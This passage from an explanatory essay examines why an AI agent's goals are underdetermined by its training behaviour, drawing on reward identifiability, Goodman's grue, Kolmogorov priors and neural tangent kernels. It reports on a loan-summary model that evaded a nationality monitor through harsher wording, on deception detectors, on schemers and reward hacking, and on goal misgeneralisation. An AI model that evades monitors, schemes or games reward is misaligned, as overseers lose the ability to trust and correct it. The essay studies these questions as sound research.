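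Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a change in the environment alters where an action leads, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old data equally well and gives the action that average in the new environment.

The change can be just a shift in the probabilities of outcomes that were already possible. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, and its average reward is 2. The rewards could be 2 and 2, or 10 and $-6$. If the first room becomes 60% likely, the average stays at 2 for the first pair of rewards but rises to 3.6 for the second, and more extreme pairs would widen the gap. Because the new average weights the rooms differently, it can take any value even when the old average is fixed at 2.

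This strong result depends on letting the reward for an action vary with where the action leads, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A learning method may still pick a reward function that works well in a new environment, but the old data can't guarantee that it will. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that observing the optimal policy in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, but the forecaster here has seen the agent in only one environment.

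### What it would mean to have an objective

Replacing the reward function, which an observer merely fits to behaviour, with a better definition of "objective" may not give better predictions. In 2023 Rohin Shah, who devised the comparison of the two tic-tac-toe players, argued that no available definition meets both of the requirements people have for AI systems built from large neural networks. The definition must describe something we can confidently expect these systems to have, and knowing a system's objective in that sense must let us predict what it will do in novel situations. Shah considered several definitions and found that each met only one of these requirements.

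| What "objective" means | Can we expect systems to have one? | Does it predict novel behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function used in training | Yes | No |
| A measure inside the network that it uses to evaluate outcomes in a search | No | Yes |
| Something inside the network that loosely resembles pursuing a goal | Yes | No |
| Any function that all of its behaviour maximises | Yes | No |
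| A simple function that all of its behaviour maximises | No | Yes |
| Any function that its behaviour in training maximises | Yes | No |

The CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin they had been rewarded for reaching, illustrate the problem with the training reward.

The definition is empty if it allows any function that fits all of a system's behaviour. There is always a function that gives 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The system maximises this function perfectly, but nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system will do. A simple function, such as the number of paperclips in the world, would predict a great deal. Shah sees no strong argument that trained networks must have an objective like that, or an internal search that uses one. The last row of the table covers candidate goals, which can imply different behaviour in novel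 situations.

All six cases have the same explanation. A definition that met both demands would let us predict how future networks will behave in novel situations, and Shah thinks we do not understand networks well enough to do that. His survey of definitions illustrates this claim but does not prove that a better definition is impossible, and he says he would not be shocked if people could eventually make such predictions.

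He is also willing to predict some things now. He expects GPT-3, an early large language model, to continue in English when given an English sentence it has never seen. He doubts predictions about much less familiar situations, such as an AI system getting the chance to carry out a plan that would end in catastrophe. For instance, knowing that a system has a good concept of manipulation would not tell us whether it will use the concept to protect people from propaganda or to persuade them to give it more autonomy.

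In the mazes that Brown and Young used, a single score for each object predicted most of the agents' choices. This is not a counterexample, because the scores came from mazes in which the agents had already had to choose between two objects. For the coin and the exit, this would be like having already seen the agent choose between them.

Shah suggests that instead of saying an AI system has an objective, people state their prediction directly and give the reason for it. A forecaster would then say that the agent has always gone to the side with both objects, and give a reason for predicting that it will now go right. This makes a missing reason easier to notice, though it doesn't supply one.

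### The agent's beliefs are unknown too

Suppose the agent can see the coin on the right but cannot see the exit, and it thinks there is a probability $q$ that the exit is on the right as well. Going right is worth $a+qb$ to it and going left is worth $(1-q)b$, so it goes right when

$$a>(1-2q)\,b.$$

If $q$ is one half or more, the agent goes right even if it values the exit a hundred times as much as the coin. Because the two objects were always together in training, the agent could easily believe that the exit is near the coin. So even if someone ran the new episode and the agent went right, it might want the coin, or it might want the exit and be looking in the wrong place. The observer has to infer the goal and the belief together, and different combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour.

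Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe this problem in language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To test a tool that detects it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The labels depend on what the model believes and is trying to do. Smith and colleagues think this is difficult to establish at best, and that for current models the evidence may not determine it at all.

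If a model makes a statement in one conversation and contradicts it in another, it may be lying in the second. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes, in which case both statements could be honest. Smith and colleagues found that prompts sometimes seem to have this effect.

Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't penalise. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor at all. They think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say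 finding out would take further investigation.

The observer also needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goal. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume near-optimal behaviour, even though people depart from it in known ways, such as in how they discount the future. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that trying to learn both the goal and how the agent pursues it from the same behaviour makes the ambiguity worse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent maximised utility perfectly, generalised perfectly to new environments, and acted in full view of an observer who could design those environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

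### What an observer can predict when the goal is known

Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who knows an agent's goal and that the agent is competent, and they work out how much this knowledge helps when the environment changes. They assume the agent chooses whatever it expects to give the highest utility and is *grounded*, meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the original environment. The observer has watched that environment too, but does not know how the agent thinks its actions produce those effects.

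Bellot and colleagues define a preference gap as the utility the agent expects from one action minus the utility it expects from another. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap runs from $-1$ to $1$. The observer calculates the smallest gap across all models of the world consistent with the record. If the smallest gap for action $d$ over action $d^*$ is above zero, the agent will not choose $d^*$. An agent is *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one action in this way, and *strongly predictable* if only one action remains.

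In the medical example, a second drug sets patients' blood pressure to a fixed level. In the original environment, 40% of patients were already at that level.

| Patients in the original environment | Share | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already at the level the drug would set | 40% | 1/2 | all |
| At another level | 60% | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The record shows how the 40% will do, because the drug changes nothing for them, but it only shows how the other 60% do without the drug. The agent could believe that all of that 60% would recover with the drug, or that none would, and its belief could differ between the treatments.

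Treatment A's expected success rate is therefore at least 0.2, from half of the 40%, and at most $0.2+0.6=0.8$. For B it is at least 0.4 and at most 1. B's smallest possible advantage over A is $0.4-0.8=-0.4$, and A's over B is $0.2-1=-0.8$. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record has still narrowed the possibilities a little, since without it both numbers would be $-1$.

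Theorem 1 in the paper turns this calculation into a general test. When the agent has no information about the individual case before it chooses, an observer can rule out $d^*$ exactly when some other action $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y{=}1,z)-\big[P_{d^*}(Y{=}1,z)+1-P_{d^*}(z)\big]>0.$$

Here $Y=1$ is a good outcome and $z$ is the condition that the change imposes, in this case the fixed blood pressure. The first term is the worst result $d$ could have, counting only the good outcomes in cases where $z$ already held. The bracket is the best result $d^*$ could have, which also counts every case where $z$ did not hold as a good outcome. If no pair of actions passes the test, the observer cannot rule out any action, because each is the agent's choice under some model that fits the record. The full theorem has extra terms for what the agent knows about the individual case.

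The formula becomes easier to interpret if $z$ was equally common whichever action the agent took. Let $p$ be the share of cases where it held, and let $q_d$ and $q_{d^*}$ be the success rates in those cases. The observer can then rule out $d^*$ only if

$$q_d-q_{d^*}>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Two success rates can differ by at most 1. So if the new condition held in half of the recorded cases or fewer, the observer cannot rule out any action, however large the difference in success rates. With the success rates from the medical example, the observer could rule out treatment A only if $z$ held in more than two thirds of cases.

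| How often the new condition held in the record | Smallest gap in favour of B | Can the observer rule out A? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −1.0 | No |
| 40% of cases | −0.4 | No |
| 60% of cases | −0.1 | No |
| 80% of cases | +0.2 | Yes |
| Always | +0.5 | Yes |

Under these assumptions, someone who knows the agent's goal but nothing else about its reasoning can predict what it will do in a new condition only if that condition was common in the record of its past behaviour.

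Less favourable assumptions make the prediction weaker. If the agent's beliefs about the original environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the two smallest gaps in the medical example fall to about $-0.55$ and $-0.88$. The agent might also be pursuing its own idea of health, which the observer cannot measure. If that idea agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement is good, Bellot and colleagues get lower bounds of $-0.64$ and $-0.82$. If nobody knows how that idea relates to the measured outcome, both bounds are $-1$. They are also $-1$ if the agent knows that something about the environment has changed but nobody knows how.

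An agent's behaviour leaves some questions about its intentions almost entirely open. Bellot and colleagues call an agent fair in intention if it believes that a person's group makes no difference to how well its decision turns out for that person. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with this belief, so behaviour alone can never show that an agent intends to be unfair. Nor can it show that the agent's intentions are close to fair.

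These results cover every model of the world that fits the record, including very strange ones. An observer with grounds for excluding some of these models can get tighter bounds, and Bellot and colleagues show that even modest assumptions about which causes are at work are enough. Such assumptions can matter a great deal, as the example of the coin and the exit shows. The two were never apart in the record, so the share $p$ is zero. Even if the forecaster knew that the agent wanted the coin, both bounds would be $-1$, because the agent might believe that it can only pick up a coin next to an exit. Nothing this agent has done counts against that possibility, so dismissing it, as nearly everyone would, depends on a judgement about what agents are likely to learn.

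## Narrowing the choice by simplicity and naturalness

Most people would dismiss the idea that the agent believes it can pick up a coin only next to an exit, because the belief seems needlessly complicated. They would dismiss a goal such as "get the coin until Friday, then reach the exit" for the same reason. They would be applying Occam's razor, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, summarize as keeping the simplest theory consistent with the observations. In probabilistic terms, the razor gives each hypothesis a prior, the weight it has before anyone observes the behaviour.

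Evidence usually corrects a poor prior, but this record fits the coin and the exit equally well as goals, so the forecaster's odds between them remain at their prior values.

### Green and grue

Goodman's best-known puzzle shows that simplicity depends on vocabulary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) presents it, every emerald examined before some time $t$ is green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before $t and green, or not examined before $t$ and blue. The emeralds examined so far are therefore all grue as well as green, so they support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But a grue emerald that is not examined before $t$ is blue.

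Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we have to mention a time to define "grue". But if we start with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise, we have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a time. The two languages have exactly the same structure, so nothing in their grammar or meanings shows which words are the simple ones.

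The example of the coin and the exit has the same structure as grue. Suppose an observer records which side the coin is on in each episode and whether the coin and the exit are together or apart. In this vocabulary, the exit's side is "the coin's side if they are together, and the other side if they are apart". "Go to the exit" then looks like grue, since it agrees with "go to the coin" throughout the record and switches when the two are apart. If the observer instead records the exit's side and whether the two are together, "go to the coin" is the rule that switches. Both vocabularies describe every possible episode completely.

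The same choice affects similarity. The table uses the kernel from the earlier calculations and gives every listed feature a weight of 0.5.

| Features listed | Differences from right-hand episodes | Differences from left-hand episodes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin's side, exit's side | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin's side, together or apart | 1 | 2 | +0.76 |
| Exit's side, together or apart | 2 | 1 | −0.76 |

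Both lists have two equally weighted features. A forecaster who objects that "together or apart" is not a proper feature is repeating the objection to "grue", and needs a reason that doesn't rest on a prior choice of words.

### Simplicity in bits

Perhaps one language could serve for everything. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A thousand 9s in a row has a short program, while a random thousand-digit number has none much shorter than the number itself. Formally,

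$$K_U(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits and $U$ is a universal machine, meaning one that can imitate any other. A common way to turn this into a prior is to give each hypothesis a weight of $2^{-K}$, so that every extra bit halves its weight.

The measure depends on the machine, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. For any other machine $T$ there is a constant $b_T$ such that, for every $x$,

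$$K_U(x)\le K_T(x)+b_T.$$

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) starts by numbering all the machines. Suppose $T$ is number $i$. When $U$ is given $i$ followed by $T$'s shortest program for $x$, it simulates $T$ running that program and produces $x$. If $i$ takes $\ell$ bits to write, the prefix encoding it takes $2\ell+1$ bits, because it also has to mark where the number ends. This length doesn't depend on $x$. When both machines are universal, the argument also works with $T$ and $U$ swapped, so the lengths of their shortest programs for any $x$ differ by at most a constant $c$.

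*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov, who expected complexity values from different reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Differences that small would make the complexity of a text as long as *War and Peace* practically unique.

Goals such as "get the coin" have short descriptions, so the choice of machine can reverse their ranking. Suppose one machine needs 10 bits to describe the goal of getting the coin and 20 for the exit, while another needs 20 for the coin and 10 for the exit. The description lengths for each goal differ by only 10 bits between machines, so the theorem holds with $c=10$. Yet the prior favours the coin by 1,024 to 1 on the first machine and the exit by 1,024 to 1 on the second. A ranking is guaranteed to stay the same on another machine only if the two hypotheses differ by more than $2c$ bits. If $c$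 is in the hundreds, two goals that each take less than a hundred bits cannot differ by that much. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) also cautions that the constant can be arbitrarily large and has an important effect on short strings.

Enough evidence against one of two hypotheses would outweigh any fixed simplicity advantage it has, measured in bits, but a longer record of the same kind would not provide that evidence here.

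Rathmanner and Hutter point out that any string, however intricate, has complexity 1 on some specially built machine. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance and avoid it by assuming that the reference machine is natural. One test they suggest is whether the machine has a short interpreter on another machine that everyone has agreed to use. They admit that no such agreement exists, and that choosing the most natural machine would be circular. Even with an agreed machine, the test would exclude only machines that grossly favour particular strings. The two machines that disagree about the coin and the exit differ by just 10 bits on each, so both could easily pass.

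Settling on a language would still not explain why simpler hypotheses should be true more often. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann has argued that learning theory gives no reason to prefer them, because equally efficient algorithms could favour the most complex ones. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that he leaves out key elements of the theory, but they defend a pragmatic basis for practical algorithms, not a proof that Occam's razor finds the truth. The guarantees in this branch of learning theory also cover only new cases that come from the same source as the old ones, which excludes an episode where the coin and the exit are apart.

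Kolmogorov complexity can also measure similarity. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* uses it in a theory of how people and animals generalise, in which two things are similar if a short program turns one into the other. A program must move the exit to turn the new episode into a right-hand one, or the coin to turn it into a left-hand one. The two instructions are equally long unless the machine has a shorter code for one of the objects, and such a machine would probably favour that object as a goal too.

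### Habit, evolution and nature

Goodman answered his own riddle by appealing to past predictions. People have based far more of them on "green" than on "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses conflict and have done equally well so far, the one with better entrenched words overrides the other. This rule excludes the goal "get the coin until Friday".

Entrenchment doesn't rule out either the coin or the exit as the goal, since people have long predicted that video game players will head for both. When two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither is better entrenched, Goodman calls them *nonprojectible*. The forecaster may not rely on either, and so has no basis in entrenchment for predicting the new episode. That answer is defensible, but it doesn't help someone who needs a forecast. Entrenchment also depends on the forecaster's habits of speech, which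 the agent may not share.

W. V. Quine, an American philosopher who often worked with Goodman, argued in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" that people are born with a sense of which things are alike. He thought this sense works fairly well because ancestors who grouped things badly also predicted badly and left fewer descendants. Science then improves on the inherited groupings, as when zoologists class kangaroos with opossums but not with ordinary mice.

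A forecaster who trusts this sense of likeness may treat coins as one kind of thing and exits as another, and may ignore grue-like mixtures of the two. The forecaster still can't tell from it which kind the agent pursues. Quine's evolutionary argument explains why human groupings suit the human world, but the agent acquired its groupings in episodes where the coin and the exit were always together, so tracking one brought no advantage over tracking the other.

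In a 1983 paper, David Lewis proposed that some properties are perfectly natural, roughly those of fundamental physics, and that others are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. On this view, green is more natural than grue because of how the world is, whatever language anyone speaks. Lewis applied the idea to minds as well. He held that if two interpretations fit everything a person does, we should attribute a plain desire for long life rather than a desire for long life with a peculiar exception for people born on a Monday.

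This is the most useful of the three answers for goal attribution, because it rules out the Friday goal itself and not just the words for it. But a coin and an exit in a video game are both patterns of coloured dots, and a definition of either in terms of physics would be extremely long. Even if one definition were somewhat shorter, it is hard to see why that would matter to the agent.

### Wanting something and being good at getting it

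A goal, unlike a similarity metric, predicts behaviour only together with an assumption about how well the agent pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) represents that assumption as a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A complete explanation of a policy $\pi$ is a pair $(p,R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

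They are generous to the observer, who knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have never come up. Suppose, then, that an agent is known to go for the coin even when the exit is elsewhere. All of these pairs produce exactly that behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | What the agent supposedly wants |
|---|---|---|
| Gets as much reward as it can | 1 for the coin | The coin |
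| Gets as little reward as it can | −1 for the coin | To avoid the coin, at which it always fails |
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for each action the policy picks | To do whatever it does |
| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for each action the policy picks | To do anything else |

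The last three are degenerate, because they copy the policy into the planner or the reward and explain nothing. One might expect Occam's razor to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it doesn't. Take the simplest pair that produces the policy, whatever it is. A program can run that planner on that reward to obtain the policy, then add a line such as "ignore the reward and do this" and set the reward to zero. The extra instructions have a fixed, small length, so

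$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that always returns $\pi$. The other degenerate pairs need only slightly different instructions. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also costs only a few bits, so the agent that wants the coin and the agent that is perfectly bad at avoiding it are about equally simple. All this assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which they define as one where these operations are short.

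If reversing both signs adds only five bits to the description, the prior still favours the agent that wants the coin by 32 to 1. But the constants are small enough that changing the description language could erase or reverse this preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe the pair people would consider correct is far from the simplest. A full account of human irrationality would have to explain, for example, why thinking of an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that cultures differ in how they explain the same behaviour, which suggests that the explanation contains information the behaviour lacks.

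They present this part as a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. An explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people act as they do because they pursue certain desires with certain biases, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain just those desires and biases. The degenerate pairs would also contain them, inside their copy of the policy, and would be slightly longer. Critics also object that the reasoning proves too much, because physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and a "law" that simply lists everything that happens would be degenerate in the same way.

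Armstrong replies in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that the choice between two physical theories doesn't matter if they make identical predictions for ever, but the choice between theories of someone's preferences does, because someone may act on them. A household robot that thinks its owner hates coins will throw them away. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he contrasts his purpose with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats people and machines as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them. Armstrong wants to know people's preferences so that we can satisfy them.

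The theorem is less of a problem for a forecaster, who is in Dennett's position. Every row of the table predicts the same moves, so a forecaster who picks the wrong row will still be right about where the agent goes. But the theorem also implies that, for any policy, the simplest pair is about as long as the policy's shortest description. Preferring simple pairs is therefore little more than preferring simple behaviour, and attributing goals adds almost nothing to the forecast. Goals help only if the forecaster also restricts the planner, for instance by assuming that the agent is fairly competent.

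Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested such restrictions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their simulated agents moved around a grid with rewards and penalties, and some had biases, such as failing to look far ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping into a penalty. A neural network had to learn how an agent planned and then infer the agent's goal. To avoid the degenerate answers, the researchers either assumed the agents were close to optimal or gave the network some tasks where the reward was known.

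Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned only approximately, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues also had to assume that an agent plans in the same way in "sufficiently similar" environments. So someone must judge which environments are similar before this method can infer goals.

### The preferences of trained networks

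Philosophers' preferences among hypotheses may matter less than those of the training process. An arithmetic example in Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, shows how strong these can be. A neural network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw 992 problems in training. The number of ways to assign a sum to every problem and still get those 992 right is

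$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

Nearly all of these functions give nonsense on the other problems. One picked at random would get about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 right. But trained networks generalise to problems they weren't trained on, so training is nothing like a random draw from the functions that fit.

Belrose and Pope use the example against one argument that training will probably produce a *schemer*, an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The argument's premise is that far more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well sincerely. By the same reasoning, the network should have failed at addition.

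The network succeeds even though it can represent bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks scored nearly perfectly in training but below 53% on new cases, where guessing would score 50%. The same kind of network scored 98.5% with ordinary training, although bad solutions lay close by.

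Addition is an easy case for a preference for simplicity, since the right rule is short and almost every competitor is a huge list of exceptions. The same preference should eliminate "coin on Tuesdays, exit otherwise". It helps much less in choosing between two rules that are both short.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, suggests why training might favor the simpler of two goals. For the CoinRun agents, "go to the end of the level" is shorter than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", so it presumably fixes fewer of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers). In a space with three parameters, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions and fixing two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to land on the plane. The idea also fits the behavior of an agent in another game, which collected apples for points and shields for protection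 against monsters. When the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields, as if it had learned "collect both" rather than the longer "collect shields while there are monsters".

The post offers this as an untested guess. It is also a counting argument, but it counts parameter settings rather than functions. It leaves out "pick up the coin", which would have worked throughout training and is as short in English as "go to the end of the level". Which of the two is simpler for a network depends on how it processes the screen.

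Belrose and Pope warn that "simple" is ambiguous here. If it means "short in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses", calling a hypothesis simple is just another way of calling it likely. It could instead refer to observed tendencies of networks, such as their bias towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes little.

That tendency can decide between the coin and the exit, regardless of which goal sounds simpler, because it is in effect a similarity metric. Suppose the coin covers 4 pixels of the agent's screen and the exit covers 40. The new episode differs from the left-hand ones only in the position of the coin, which changes 8 pixels, and from the right-hand ones only in the position of the exit, which changes 80. A network whose output changes little when few pixels change will probably treat the new episode like a left-hand one and go to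 the exit. If the coin were larger than the exit, the network would probably go to the coin instead.

Real networks process images in more complicated ways, so measuring the bias would be better than deducing it. If 90 of 100 networks trained on the same record went to the exit, odds of 9 to 1 would be a sensible prior for the next network, provided the forecaster judged it similar enough to the others. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that models with the same perfect record can follow different rules, so the measurement may not carry over to a different design.

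### Motives that training rewards equally

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) apply the same division between evidence and prior to large AI systems. They analyze a system in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the system that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward and weakens the others. To predict which patterns will have influence once the system is in use, they draw a causal diagram and assess how far each pattern's actions would lead to its own selection.

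In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, an AI system that writes code earns reward for passing tests and for getting high scores from a second model that grades its work. The three motives that could lie behind reward hacking do about equally well here too. Mallen and Shlegeris call a system a *fitness-seeker* if it wants high scores or something else closely tied to being selected, a *schemer* if it wants long-term power, and a *kludge* if it has several narrower motives that together happen to earn the most reward.

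The motive the developers intended may earn slightly less reward than any of these, because flawed reward functions sometimes reward disobeying instructions. Mallen and Shlegeris still consider it possible because training rarely finds the best possible behaviour. Many language models finish training without ever trying the forms of cheating that would have earned more reward.

They compare the model to Bayesian inference, with selection in the role of the evidence. Where selection treats motives equally, the prior has to decide between them. But they list several sources for that prior, and these disagree:

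| Consideration | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges | One motive covers every situation and may need fewer parameters |
| Number of possible goals | Schemers over fitness-seekers | A great many long-term goals all lead to scheming |
| Speed | Kludges over fitness-seekers, and those over schemers | Habits need less reasoning, and a schemer must also work out why reward serves its goal |
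| Imitation of people | The intended motive | The system first learned from human writing, and its developers describe the intended motive to it |

Belrose and Pope would remove the row about the number of goals, but the other rows still conflict. To choose a motive, the forecaster must therefore decide how to weigh the reasons for each, and no behaviour in training guides that decision.

In principle the tie is not exact. Developers can credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward will accept, even though its developers will then try to train the tendency out, whereas a system that wants lasting influence will decline. A schemer might also be at a disadvantage if it takes risks in training, such as trying to copy itself elsewhere. The model has a larger gap, according to a 2026 clarification. It leaves out what happens when a system reflects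 on its own motives, and that reflection might turn out to be their main cause. The clarification also predicts that motives will keep changing after release as systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other, so even a perfect prior about what training produces could go out of date.

### Whether one prior serves both methods

For the coin and the exit, a single prior can affect both methods in the same way. A reason to favour the coin would raise its weight in the metric and its reward in the goal, moving both forecasts to the right. No purely logical notion of simplicity provides such a reason, but a fact about the network might, such as which object it detects more easily.

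The two methods give different results when a feature never changed in the record. In Shah's comparison of two tic-tac-toe players, every recorded game had the same rules. A metric that is penalized for each feature it uses will leave out the rules, because including them doesn't improve any forecast. It will therefore predict that a player keeps making its old moves after someone reverses the rules. "Win the game" refers to the rules indirectly and is no longer than "get three in a row", so a preference for short goals doesn't settle whether the player will keep its old moves or change them.

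Occam's razor thus favors the table player if the forecaster applies it to metrics, but doesn't narrow the choice if applied to goals. A forecaster who appeals to simplicity has to specify what is supposed to be simple. For a trained system, the most relevant candidate is the computation the network learned, and its length may bear little relation to the length of a metric or goal in any notation.

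## Reading the choice off the trained network

One might object that a forecaster with a copy of the trained network doesn't need to choose a metric or a goal. The network's parameters already determine which way it will go when the coin and the exit are apart, so on this view the forecaster should inspect the network instead of guessing.

### How training on one input changes another

Training does give a network its own similarity metric. Write $f(x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is a list showing how fast that output changes as each parameter changes. The neural tangent kernel compares the gradients at two inputs by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

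$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

The kernel is large when changing the parameters tends to move both outputs in the same direction.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives what this means for training. Suppose the network trains on one input, $x_u$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on $x_u$ fastest:

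$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\ell'\,\nabla f(x_u).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell'$ is how fast the error rises as the output rises. The same parameters also produce the output on every other input $x_o$, so that output changes too, by approximately

$$\Delta f(x_o)\approx\nabla f(x_o)\cdot\Delta w=-\eta\,\ell'\,K(x_o,x_u).$$

A correction on one input therefore spreads to other inputs in proportion to the kernel. When Ren trained a network on a handwritten "4", the network became more likely to call a "9" a "4", while its predictions for a "0" hardly changed. Ren calls the kernel a model-specific measure of similarity. It matches human judgement about digits, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

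A network with four parameters shows how this could settle the case of the coin and the exit. As before, $c$ and $e$ are the positions of the coin and the exit ($+1$ for right, $-1$ for left). Let the output be

$$f=pq\,c+rs\,e,$$

where a positive output means "go right". Network A starts with $p=r=0$, $q=2$ and $s=1$. Network B is the same except that $q=1$ and $s=2$. Both output zero for every episode before training. At that point A's kernel is $4cc'+ee'$ and B's is $cc'+4ee'$. Now train both in very small steps until they fit the record.

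| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting kernel, right-hand episode with itself | 5 | 5 |
| Starting kernel, new episode with right-hand episode | 3 | −3 |
| Trained output, both on the right | +1 | +1 |
| Trained output, both on the left | −1 | −1 |
| Trained output, coin right and exit left | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Whenever training raises A's output on a right-hand episode by 5 units, it raises A's output on the new episode by 3. In B, the same increase on a right-hand episode comes with a decrease of 3 on the new one. The two networks have the same design, training and perfect record, but A goes to the coin and B to the exit because their starting values differed. So the objection is right that each network contains a definite answer.

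### From one step to the whole training run

A trained network is the result of many such steps, and the kernel can change along the way. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added the steps together. If the steps are tiny, the final output is

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i a_i\,K_{\text{path}}(x,x_i),\qquad K_{\text{path}}(x,x')=\int\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')\,dt,$$

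where the sum runs over the training examples, $b$ is the output before training, and the integral follows the parameters through the whole run. The weight $a_i$ reflects how strongly example $i$ pulled on the output. Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect store their training examples and match each new input against them. That would make every such network a similarity-based predictor.

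The formula is weaker than it looks, because $a_i$ depends on the new input $x$. In an ordinary kernel method, the weights are fixed in advance, and a new input affects the prediction only through its similarity to past cases. Domingos acknowledged this difference in a remark after the proof, and *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) described the question of whether the result yields a true kernel machine as still under discussion.

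Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) also pointed out, in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, that real training takes steps large enough to depart noticeably from the smooth path in the theorem. Their own version follows the actual steps and is exact, provided that the network starts with the same output for every input. For classifiers with the usual loss function, they also remove the dependence of the weights on the new input. This requires saving the parameters at every training step and computing the new input's gradient at several points along each step.

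An approximation that needs less computation is available when a language model is being fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples after its main training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the tangent-kernel account on 14 language tasks and found that it often described fine-tuning well when the task was framed as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel grows or shrinks during fine-tuning but keeps almost the same proportions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the starting kernel. Similarly, in the small network, A's kernel grows by about 8% during training, but the ratio of 3 to 5 never changes.

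None of this helps the forecaster much with the new episode. To compute the kernel, they need the network's gradient on that episode, which means running the network on it and then working backwards through the calculation. Running the network already produces the output, so anyone who can write the episode down in a form the network accepts can see that A outputs $+0.6$ without computing the kernel. If nobody can write it down, because it is a conversation that nobody has had yet or a building that the robot has not entered, nobody can compute the kernel either.

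The kernel is more useful for predicting what training will do before it happens, since a forecaster can compute the kernel from the starting parameters. It can also help explain a prediction by identifying the past cases the prediction is based on.

### Which past cases were responsible?

Influence functions are the usual tool for that explanation. They estimate how the model's error on a test input $z'$ would change if someone removed a training example $z$ and trained the model again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

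$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z),$$

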